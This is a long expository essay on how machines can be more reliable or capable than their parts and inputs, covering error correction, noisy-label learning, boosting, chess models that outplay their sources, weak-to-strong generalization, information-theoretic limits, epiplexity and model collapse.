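The human brain is a general intelligence with unreliable parts, and von Neumann wondered whether it used something like multiplexing. He warned against reading too much into the comparison, because nerves also carry signals of varying strength. Averaging N copies of such a signal reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so a hundred copies make it ten times smaller, whereas majority voting on 0s and 1s reduces errors exponentially.

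A better code can overcome this. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses one found in grid cells, which help mammals track their location. Groups of these cells fire in repeating patterns with different spacings. Each pattern fits many locations, but only the true location fits all the patterns well. Zlokapa and colleagues used this code to design a network of noisy artificial neurons that can compute as reliably as desired if the noise is below a threshold.

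Their simulated network, with ten spacings and 3,000 copies of each pattern, could tolerate connections that failed 70% of the time and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. A failed connection gives no signal instead of the opposite one, so the network can still work when the failure rate is above one half. They estimate that real neurons have a lower failure rate, about 50%, and less noise, about 0.5. Nobody has shown that the brain computes this way, but the result weakens the argument that neurons are too noisy for reliable thought.

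Quantum computers are a hardware test of the threshold idea, because their basic units, called qubits, fail far more often than transistors. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Potter (2026) reports an experiment on a machine made by Quantinuum. Because the qubits' error rate was below the threshold, adding more of them made the whole more reliable. Each step up in the size of the error-correcting code cut errors by a factor of about twelve, down to about five in a million.

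### When parts fail together

All these results require a fault rate below some threshold, and the standard proofs also require faults to be independent. Von Neumann assumed independence for simplicity, but said it was "a good deal more realistic" to assume that faults depend on one another and on the state of the machine.

Von Neumann was especially worried about circuits with feedback. Consider a gate that should switch on at every second tick of a clock. If it misses its turn once, it may keep switching on at the wrong ticks until another fault corrects it. He wrote that such a machine "remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". In a bundle of a thousand such gates, each feeding only itself, no gate can correct another's mistakes. The shuffling in the restoring organ is meant to prevent this by mixing each wire's signal with those of different neighbours on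 every pass.

Shuffling cannot help when all the copies have the same flaw. This matters most in software, where three copies of a program contain the same bugs, so a vote among them is useless. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed having separate teams write programs to the same specification and taking a vote among the results. The method depends on the teams making mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written separately at two universities. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, says each program went through a million tests, and quotes the conclusion that the assumption of independence "does not hold" for this problem. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that the programs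 were extremely reliable individually, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can make programs fail together much more often. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, independently, they fail together once in 100 million. If a tenth of each program's failures come from a misunderstanding that both teams share, they fail together about once in 100,000 runs, or a thousand times as often. The experiment covered a single problem, so its exact rates may not apply to others, but it shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent errors. The question is relevant again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. Versions written by the same model are likely to share more mistakes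 than versions written by different people.

Physical parts can fail together too. Google's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports that larger codes reduced errors until the rate levelled off at about one in 10 billion per cycle. The remaining errors came from rare events, including bursts about once an hour in which neighbouring qubits failed together. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (2024) shows that, in theory, if something like a cosmic ray occasionally pushes the fault rate of an entire two-dimensional code above the threshold, the code loses its threshold altogether. Engineers then have to prevent or contain such events, because extra qubits alone are not enough.

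### Reliability needs a design

A machine can therefore be more reliable than its parts, provided that the parts are good enough and their faults sufficiently independent. This removes one possible obstacle to building general intelligence. But in von Neumann's method, the engineer first designs the network as though its gates were perfect, and only then replaces wires with bundles and adds restoring organs.

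Redundancy thus protects an existing design. If that design multiplies numbers, the machine will multiply them reliably, but duplicating its parts will not make it play chess. If the design contains a mistake, the machine will repeat it reliably, because redundancy prevents what Turing called errors of functioning but not errors of conclusion.

A learning procedure is also a design. Engineers can use redundancy to run gradient descent correctly on faulty chips, but what the network learns still depends on its training examples and the procedure.

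## Learners that surpass their teachers

A learner that fits its training examples perfectly also fits the errors in their labels. If a learner cannot fit every example, it has to learn the pattern that explains most of them. When the errors follow no pattern of their own, the learned pattern will usually be the true one, and the learner will give better answers than the labels it was trained on.

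### Learning from wrong labels

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates this with a customs official who wants a rule for recognizing smugglers by their appearance. During training, officers search every traveler and tell the official who was smuggling. Suppose the official has 1,000 possible rules, one of which is correct. If the searches are always accurate, the official can discard any rule that disagrees with a single result. After 55 travelers, the official can be 98% sure that any remaining rule is right at least 80% of the time.

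This method fails if officers sometimes miss a hidden package or arrest someone whose bag another person has used. One wrong label can eliminate the correct rule. Angluin and Laird's remedy is to keep the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Let n be the chance that a label is wrong, independently for each traveler, and let d be the fraction of travelers that a rule misjudges. The rule disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

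d(1 − n) + (1 − d)n = n + d(1 − 2n)

For the correct rule, d is zero, so the rate is n. Every other rule has a higher rate as long as n is below one half. For example, if 40% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of them, and a rule that misjudges 10% of travelers disagrees with 42%. With enough examples, the official can tell these two rules apart and learn a nearly perfect rule, even though only 60% of the labels were right.

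Learning from noisy labels takes more examples. With perfect labels, the gap between those two rules would be ten percentage points instead of two. Random variation in a sample shrinks only with the square root of its size, so a gap one fifth as wide takes about 25 times as many examples to detect. In general, the number grows as 1/(1 − 2n)², where n is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many examples at an error rate of 10%, 25 times at 40% and 2,500 times at 49%. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so no number of examples is enough. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, this rate of growth cannot be improved by much.

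The official does not need to know the error rate in advance, because the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels gives an estimate of it. But the correct rule has to be on the list, which depends on inductive bias, and the official has to see the travelers correctly even when the labels are wrong. Searching for the best rule can also be slow. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for some very simple kinds of rule, which computer scientists take as a sign that no method is fast in every case. They also found a fast method for one important family of logical formulas.

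Whether the errors are independent matters more than how many there are. In one of Angluin and Laird's examples, there are two kinds of item, and the correct rule classifies both as positive. The rare kind makes up 10% of the examples and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while the common kind makes up 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule conflicts with 49.2% of all labels, which is fewer than half, but a rule that classifies only the common kind as positive conflicts with 47.2%. The learner therefore chooses the wrong rule, and more examples make it more certain to do so.

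Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered the worst case, in which an adversary who knows the correct rule replaces some examples with whatever will do the most damage. To keep the learner's error rate below ε, the adversary's share of the examples must stay below ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy, the limit is about 9%. Above that limit, the adversary can make the examples for two different rules look identical, so the learner can't tell which rule is correct, however much data or computing power it has. If the errors were random instead, the same learner could reach 90% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong.

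### Strong rules from weak ones

Poor rules can also be combined into a good one when the labels are correct. A rule such as "an email with three exclamation marks is spam" may be right only slightly more often than a coin toss. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that finds only such weak rules could be turned into one that finds accurate rules. Robert Schapire proved in 1989 that it could. The technique is known as boosting, and he and Yoav Freund later developed a practical version called AdaBoost.

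AdaBoost gives every training example a weight. Suppose ten emails each have a weight of 0.1, and the first rule classifies six of them correctly. The algorithm raises the weight of the four misclassified emails to 0.125 each and lowers the others to about 0.083. Each group now has half of the total weight, so the first rule does no better than chance on the new weights. The next rule has to beat chance on these weights, so it must correctly classify some of the emails that the first rule got wrong. After many rounds, the algorithm combines all the rules in a vote in which the more accurate ones count for more.

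If every rule beats chance by at least g on its own round's weights, the fraction of training examples that the final vote gets wrong after T rounds is at most

exp(−2g²T)

Rules that are 60% accurate have a g of 0.1, so the bound is exp(−0.02T), which falls below 1% after 231 rounds. Rules that are 51% accurate need about 23,000 rounds. Unlike Condorcet's theorem, boosting does not need independent errors to begin with, because the changing weights force each new rule to differ from the earlier ones.

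For the method to work, some simple rule must beat chance for every weighting of the training examples. This condition fails if the simple rules cannot express the right answer in combination. The method also relies on correct labels. If someone has marked a genuine email as spam, sensible rules will keep classifying it as genuine, and the algorithm will give it more and more weight. The bound covers only the training examples, so accuracy on new emails also depends on having enough examples for the complexity of the final vote.

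### Chess models that outplay their sources

A model that learns by imitation has only a record of what people did, without correct labels. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "transcendence" for cases where such a model outperforms everyone it learned from.

Researchers trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The site's full collection for the period contained about a billion games. The models were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

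At a temperature close to zero, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This was a large gain for the model limited to 1000, since a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its sources, and at a temperature of 1 none of the models did.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the result at a temperature of 1 was unavoidable in their idealized setting, where every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question and the model has unlimited data. A model that imitates the experts perfectly then gives each answer with a probability equal to the average of theirs, so its expected score is the average of their scores. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model is expected to score 60%. An average cannot exceed the highest score, so the model cannot beat the best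 expert, and the poor-input objection holds in this setting.

Lowering the temperature gets around the theorem because the model no longer imitates the average. Suppose two players each find the right move in a certain position 40% of the time. Otherwise, one moves the queen to a bad square and the other loses a rook. A model that imitates both gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. Near a temperature of zero, it always plays the right move, which amounts to a vote in which the most common move wins. Condorcet's jurors must be right more than half the time because they have only two possible verdicts. With many possible moves, the right one can win with much less than half the vote, as long as the mistakes differ.

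The same method can even outperform a single player whose mistakes are random, because the mistakes are spread over many moves while the good move recurs.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. At the lower temperature, the model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and a vote removes blunders that few other players would make.

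Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players' mistakes are too much alike. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the errors that separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player are not random. In positions common enough to compare, the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because there were only three groups of players and the comparison left out most of the middle of the game.

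The vote also cannot be a literal count for most of a game, because nearly every position in the data is unique after about fifteen moves. The network has to treat different positions as versions of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in its internal activity, where positions with similar prospects of winning tended to lie close together. The improvement therefore depends on the network's inductive bias as well as on the players' differing mistakes.

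### Denoising, selection and generalization

Voting is only one way for an imitator to outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three: denoising, selection and generalization. To test them, they created a fictional world of people, places and other things, connected by facts such as each person's occupation. They then trained a language model on short paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world. Because the names were fictional, the model's pretraining data could not have contained these facts.

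Denoising removes errors by a vote, as in chess, and it requires the experts to make different mistakes. In one test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had a false belief about each of the rest. After learning from 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. On a typical question, about 20 experts wrote the right answer, while the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong ones. If 30 of those 80 had shared a false belief, that wrong answer would have received the most votes.

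Selection can work even when most people share a mistake, if those who know a subject write more about it than those who don't. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about codes, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If each wrote nine tenths of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, on both subjects. Its overall score is therefore higher than either expert's, even without lowering the temperature. The theorem about averages doesn't apply here, because it holds only when both experts are equally likely to have answered any question.

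Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their facts into 5,000 topics. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, but with enough experts the model came close to perfect accuracy. However, the experts wrote unusually little about topics they didn't know. Even in the least favorable setting, they mentioned a fact from a topic they knew nothing about only a fifth as often as one from a topic they knew completely. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about what they didn't know.

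Generalization goes further by letting the model answer questions that no expert could. For example, one expert might know who wrote a novel and another where that writer was born, but no expert knows both. To say where the novel's author was born, the model has to combine the two facts. It can learn to do this only if the facts share a structure that is simpler to learn than a long list of separate answers, and if its training examples show how to combine such facts.

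The results for generalization were weaker. The model knew nearly all the separate facts and had seen 80,000 examples in which a single expert combined two facts. But it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that needed facts from different experts, compared with 20% for a method that guesses based on which names and relations tend to occur together. Varying the wording of the paragraphs raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could first write down the intermediate answer, such as the author's name. As Abreu and colleagues point out, this step splits the problem into two questions that some expert could answer, so it becomes a case of selection.

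### From chess and invented facts to general intelligence

Selection helps explain how a model trained on ordinary text could acquire the breadth that general intelligence requires. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, though few if any of the people who wrote its training text could. This breadth depends on knowledgeable people writing more about their subjects than others do, which is plausible for cryptography, where outsiders write little, but less so for diet or politics.

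Chess is better evidence about real human error than the invented facts, because its mistakes came from real players, whereas Abreu and colleagues generated theirs independently. But it is a single game with fixed rules, and 1500 is an amateur rating. Voting also fails when nearly all the players would miss a brilliant move, because at a low temperature the model plays the move it predicts they were most likely to play. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

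Imitation alone produced the smallest gain in generalization, which unfamiliar tasks depend on more. Even the questions that tested generalization all combined known facts in a way the model had already seen in training. Abreu and colleagues leave out skill discovery, their term for a model acquiring an ability that none of its sources had. Neither experiment therefore settles whether imitation can produce the part of general intelligence that deals with new kinds of problems.

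### Weak teachers and strong students

Other experiments use real language tasks and give the learner an advantage over its teacher from the start. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether people could one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. To approximate this, they had a small language model teach a large one.

They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels. They measured how much of the gap between the teacher and this copy the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

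On 22 standard sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

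The students' improvement is surprising because their training rewarded them for copying the teacher, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student should copy the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's errors. But larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, apparently because a weak model's mistakes are hard for a strong model to fit. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. On the language questions, this raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

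Burns and colleagues think the teacher mainly shows the student which task to do, while the ability comes from the student's pretraining. GPT-4 had already read much text by people who could answer such questions, and they acknowledge that this may have made the experiment artificially easy. The student surpassed its labels but not everything that went into it, so the result refutes the poor-input objection only if one counts the labels as the whole input. But pretraining on text may not be essential. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites theoretical work on the effect in much simpler models, including some whose internal features are random.

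A student can also beat a teacher that starts out ahead. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%, and examines what each knows that the other doesn't as a possible explanation. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both can answer 45, only the teacher can answer another 25, and only the student another 15. Together they can answer 85, so the student can reach 75 if it learns enough from the teacher without losing what it knew. If the student could answer only questions that the teacher could also answer, they could answer only 70 together.

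Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the student often ended up worse than its teachers when the data differed in kind from what the teachers had learned on. Their remedy uses several weak teachers and learns during training how much to rely on each. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data and tended to give more weight to the more accurate teachers.

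*Trust Functions* (2026) describes another remedy, which uses a small set of correct labels to train a network to predict when the teacher is reliable. The student then learns only from the labels that this network predicts are reliable. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, these students did about as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. Each student could also teach a larger one, with further gains at each step. The method needs far fewer correct labels than ordinary training.

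In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI systems did the research. Two people first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a pair of small models, and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see each method's score. Part of the gain may therefore have come from information in the scores, much as Ashby's chess machine would learn from the results of its games.

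The best method also worked on other tasks, although less consistently. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still twice what the human researchers' methods achieved. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's judgments was too crude, because the model had to answer with a single letter, A or B, without reasoning first.

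## Whether computation can add to what the data contain

The chess models and the students of weak teachers outdid their sources by removing errors, and the information they needed was already in their data or earlier training. These results are compatible with a stricter version of the poor-input objection, which is that a program can clean up or rearrange the information in its inputs but never add to it. Two theorems support this version.

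### Two theorems about processing

Information theory measures information by how much uncertainty it removes. The result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. If a witness reports the toss correctly 90% of the time, the report carries 0.53 bits about it. A listener who passes the report on with the same accuracy produces a second-hand version that is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. The data processing inequality states the general rule. If X is the fact of interest, Y is the data about it and Z is anything computed from Y alone, then

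I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the number of bits that one thing carries about the other.

This rule also applies to voting. The reports of three independent witnesses together carry 0.86 bits. Their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time but carries only 0.82 bits, because it leaves out whether the witnesses all agreed. A vote can therefore be more accurate than any single source but contain less information than all of them together. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that randomness inside a program also adds no information about a subject unless it is somehow connected with that subject.

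The second theorem concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given object. Legg and Hutter used the same measure to weight their environments. The digits 01 repeated 500,000 times make a string of a million digits, but a one-line program prints it, so its complexity is tiny. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. If K stands for this complexity and a program f turns x into f(x), then

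K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant. The reason is simple: anyone who has the shortest program for x, and also has f, can print f(x) by running one after the other. A multiplication table up to 1,000 × 1,000 has a million entries, but its complexity is very low, because a two-line program prints all of them.

Applied to machine learning, the theorems seem to imply that a trained network cannot contain more than its training program and data did, because it is the output of running that program on that data. By the same reasoning, a second network trained on text the first one wrote cannot gain anything either. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) defend a current form of this argument in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They say that if a model learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training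 produces a copy of the predecessor, while imperfect training produces differences that may as easily be harmful as useful.

Both theorems are true, but they in effect assume an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom everything that follows from the data is already present. A printed multiplication table would be very useful to a shopkeeper without a calculator but not to such an observer, who could derive every entry from a few axioms of arithmetic. Turing objected to the same assumption when he complained that people credit anyone who knows a fact with knowing all its consequences. Zenil and colleagues treat the theorems as an upper limit, and agree that with finite resources, different search methods can reach different parts of the same information.

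Processing also helps real learners because their data are limited. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) studied a program that sorts items into two kinds by comparing each one with the average of some labeled examples of each kind. They proved that no processing of the items can help the best possible classifier, but that some processing helps this program for any finite number of examples. Suppose each item consists of 1,000 noisy measurements, there are ten labeled examples of each kind, and the best possible classifier would be wrong 2.3% of the time. By their formula, the program is wrong about 30% of the time. If another program first condenses the measurements to 100 numbers while preserving the difference between the two kinds, the error rate falls to about 10%. This gain requires more than calculation, because the condensing program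 has to learn where the difference lies, which it can do from many unlabeled items.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Computation is most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, while finding 89 from 8,633 alone by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes 24 divisions. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method could recover them from their product on an ordinary computer in a human lifetime. By the classical measure of information, a person who is told the two primes learns nothing, because the product already determined them, yet that person may now be able to read other people's encrypted messages.

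Multiplying large primes is thought to be a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography rests on the assumption that such functions exist.

Mathematical proof has a similar gap. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has a checker that tests whether each step follows. In principle, a short program could find every proof by generating all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and keeping those Lean accepts. But with 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of just 100 characters. A practical prover needs a good way to choose which steps to try, which the short program lacks.

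A model can acquire this sense by practice. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent problems and try to prove them in Lean. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than a model with 671 billion parameters did with four attempts at each. The proof checker adds little information in Kolmogorov's sense, because it is a fixed program of modest size. But each time it accepts or rejects a proof, the learner gets an answer it could not reliably have worked out alone.

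### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. They begin with three consequences of the classical theory that conflict with experience, which they call paradoxes:

- A process that involves no chance cannot create information. Yet mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms.
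- The order of the data makes no difference to how much information they contain. Yet a text that lists two primes and then their product is easy to continue, while one that starts with the product is not.
- A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced them, so it should never need to learn anything more complicated than that process. Yet the author of a murder mystery can simply choose the murderer, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues.

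Their solution is to consider only programs that run within a time limit, T. Each program P assigns probabilities to the data X, and the best one is the one that makes this sum smallest:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the expected number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a limited learner can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to that learner.

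For example, a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time have high entropy but very low epiplexity. The best program for predicting them gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss. That program might be 100 bits long, and recording the tosses would take about 469,000 bits more. A string that repeats 01 has almost no entropy or epiplexity. Source code has much more epiplexity, because predicting it well requires a model of how its distant parts depend on one another.

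Under these definitions, a deterministic process can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that might turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. The output's classical entropy is at most 256 bits, but Finzi and colleagues proved that its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. This new information is all randomness, however, with almost no structure to learn.

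Finzi and colleagues' proof about structure is much weaker. If one-way functions exist, there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. That guarantees only a small, fixed increase each time the length doubles, far less than the growth they estimate for natural data. The case that computation can create a lot of structure therefore depends on experiments.

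### Measuring structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how the loss falls. Suppose a network reads four batches of 1,000 tokens, and its loss on each batch, just before training on it, is 8, 5, 4 and 3 bits per token. If the final network has a loss of 3 on all of them, the excess losses are 5, 2, 1 and 0 bits per token. Over 1,000 tokens per batch, these add up to 8,000 bits, which is the estimate of how much structure the network has absorbed. On a graph, it is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

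Pure noise gives an estimate of zero because the loss never falls. Very simple data give a low estimate because the loss drops almost at once. The estimate is high only when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

The loss-curve method is only a rough guide, since it subtracts one approximate length from another. Finzi and colleagues also used a more rigorous method, which takes two to ten times as long. In it, one network learns from samples that another produces, and the researchers count the bits needed to specify those samples. The loss-curve estimates were usually several times higher, but the two methods ranked data sets in much the same order. Both sets of estimates depend on the choice of network and how well the researchers tune its training.

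### Three rules for a row of cells

The clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each one is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, in which every cell gets its next value from its present value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues gave networks a starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. For an observer with unlimited computing power, the starting row and the rule leave no uncertainty about the answer. The networks' results depended heavily on the rule:

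| Rule | A cell's next value | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | The loss fell quickly, with little entropy or epiplexity |
| 30 | Its left neighbor's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbor is 1 | The loss did not fall, with maximal entropy and no epiplexity |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if either neighbor is 1 | The loss fell slowly, with some entropy and high epiplexity |

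Rule 15 is easy to predict because it only moves the row one place to the right and reverses every digit. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, and the original row has moved 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network that can recognize them can predict part of the result. All three programs are tiny and do the same amount of computation, so whether computation creates structure depends on the program.

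In another experiment with rule 54, the result depended on how much computing power the networks had. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out the row after every four steps. With little computing power, the direct method worked better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks learned more about the patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, writing out the steps suddenly worked better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the simple rule and no longer needed the longer description.

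A model trained to predict its data can also learn a method that the process behind the data never used. In one test, a program made up a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow any given symbol, and generated a sequence from it. The networks received the sequence but only part of the table. They learned to look up the probabilities they had and to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The program didn't need to estimate anything, because it had the whole table.

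### Where a chess network's knowledge comes from

A network such as AlphaZero's, which learned chess by playing against itself, has tens of millions of parameters. The rules of chess take up only a few hundred bytes, and the training program is short. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is small because anyone with the rules, the program and the starting random numbers could reproduce the network by rerunning the training. This would take thousands of hours on specialized chips.

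With unlimited computing power, the network would be unnecessary, because a short program could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end. If each turn offers 30 moves and a game lasts 80 turns, there are about 10¹¹⁸ lines. A player with a realistic amount of computing power needs shortcuts, such as how much a knight is worth in a certain kind of position, and a description of enough good shortcuts is far longer than the rules. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation itself produced the information in the network.

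Ashby held that a chess machine gets its information from the games it plays. When a machine plays against itself, the games follow from the rules and the starting random numbers, so by the classical measure they add no new information. But they do give the machine the results of a calculation that nobody had carried out before.

Such calculations can stop producing anything useful. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) used epiplexity to study language models that set problems for themselves. Without a mechanism to keep the amount of learnable information rising, the solver got worse and the problems became less varied.

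### Whether the structure is useful elsewhere

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner absorbs, whatever that structure is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar tasks, which general intelligence requires. They trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first is harder, because the network has to work out how the game could have led there, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks given the position first were much better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

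The follow-up paper *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the original, describes the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as "largely untested". The group trained small language models on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average scores on other tasks, though five points are very few for such a claim. They also selected training text to raise epiplexity as fast as possible. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this text scored 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.2% without selection and 42.8% with the best earlier method.

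Their attempt to create useful data from nothing but a model is more relevant to the objection. They rewarded one copy of GPT-2 for writing text that raised the epiplexity of another copy's training data. The second copy's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from a copy of GPT-2 that received no such reward raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain had little to do with epiplexity. There was no gain when both copies started with random parameters, so the computation was useful only to a model that had already learned from human text.

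In a related criticism, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) argue in *Compositional Objectives* that extracting structure is different from making it useful. They constructed two representations of the same data that get identical scores, although one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than chance. They also trained networks on 1.3 million photographs. A program could predict one network's output far better than another's, but the less predictable network was about twice as good for recognizing what was in the photographs (7.0% against 3.3%). Both figures are very low, and the criticism is of other researchers' shortcut for calculating epiplexity. Even so, it is consistent with the warning from Finzi and colleagues that the amount of structure indicates little about its relevance.

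### Facts that no input bears on

No amount of computing power can recover a fact about the world if nothing in the inputs depends on it. Suppose a village dug a well in some year between 1200 and 1299, all equally likely, and nobody recorded which. Identifying the year takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If a computer's data carry no information about the date, the data processing inequality implies that no computation on those data can add any, so even the best program has a one in a hundred chance of being right. A language model might still name a year, and training it on its own answers could make it name the same year every time, but that year would be no more likely to be correct.

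If a timber from the well survives, however, its growth rings depend on the weather in the years when the tree was alive, and a program can compare them with rings of known date from other trees. The calculation may be long, and without it the timber would be of little use to a historian, but the information about the date comes from the wood.

Statisticians face the same limit when they enlarge a sample artificially. A poll of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A pollster could train a model on the answers, generate 900 more and report a margin of 3 points, as if 1,000 people had replied. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that nobody can improve an estimate by adding to their own sample in this way, so the smaller margin would be false. The proof covers standard statistical estimation and leaves open whether artificial data can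 improve a model's predictions.

How far computation can make up for a poor foundation therefore depends on the subject. In chess, the rules determine the result of perfect play from every position, so a machine can in principle work it out. In mathematics, the axioms leave some questions undecided, but a machine can in principle find a proof of anything that follows from them. In history, medicine or chemistry, many answers depend on facts that have to be observed. Zenil and colleagues point out that a machine could read instruments and run experiments without human help, and its measurements would add information that it could not have calculated.

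## When poor data do ruin the result

A pollster who pads 100 real answers with 900 generated by a model gains no information, but can still go back to the real 100. If the pollster instead throws those away, trains a second model on the generated answers, a third on the second model's answers, and so on, the results will drift away from what the public said. Researchers call this model collapse, and it is some of the best evidence that poor inputs can ruin a learning machine.

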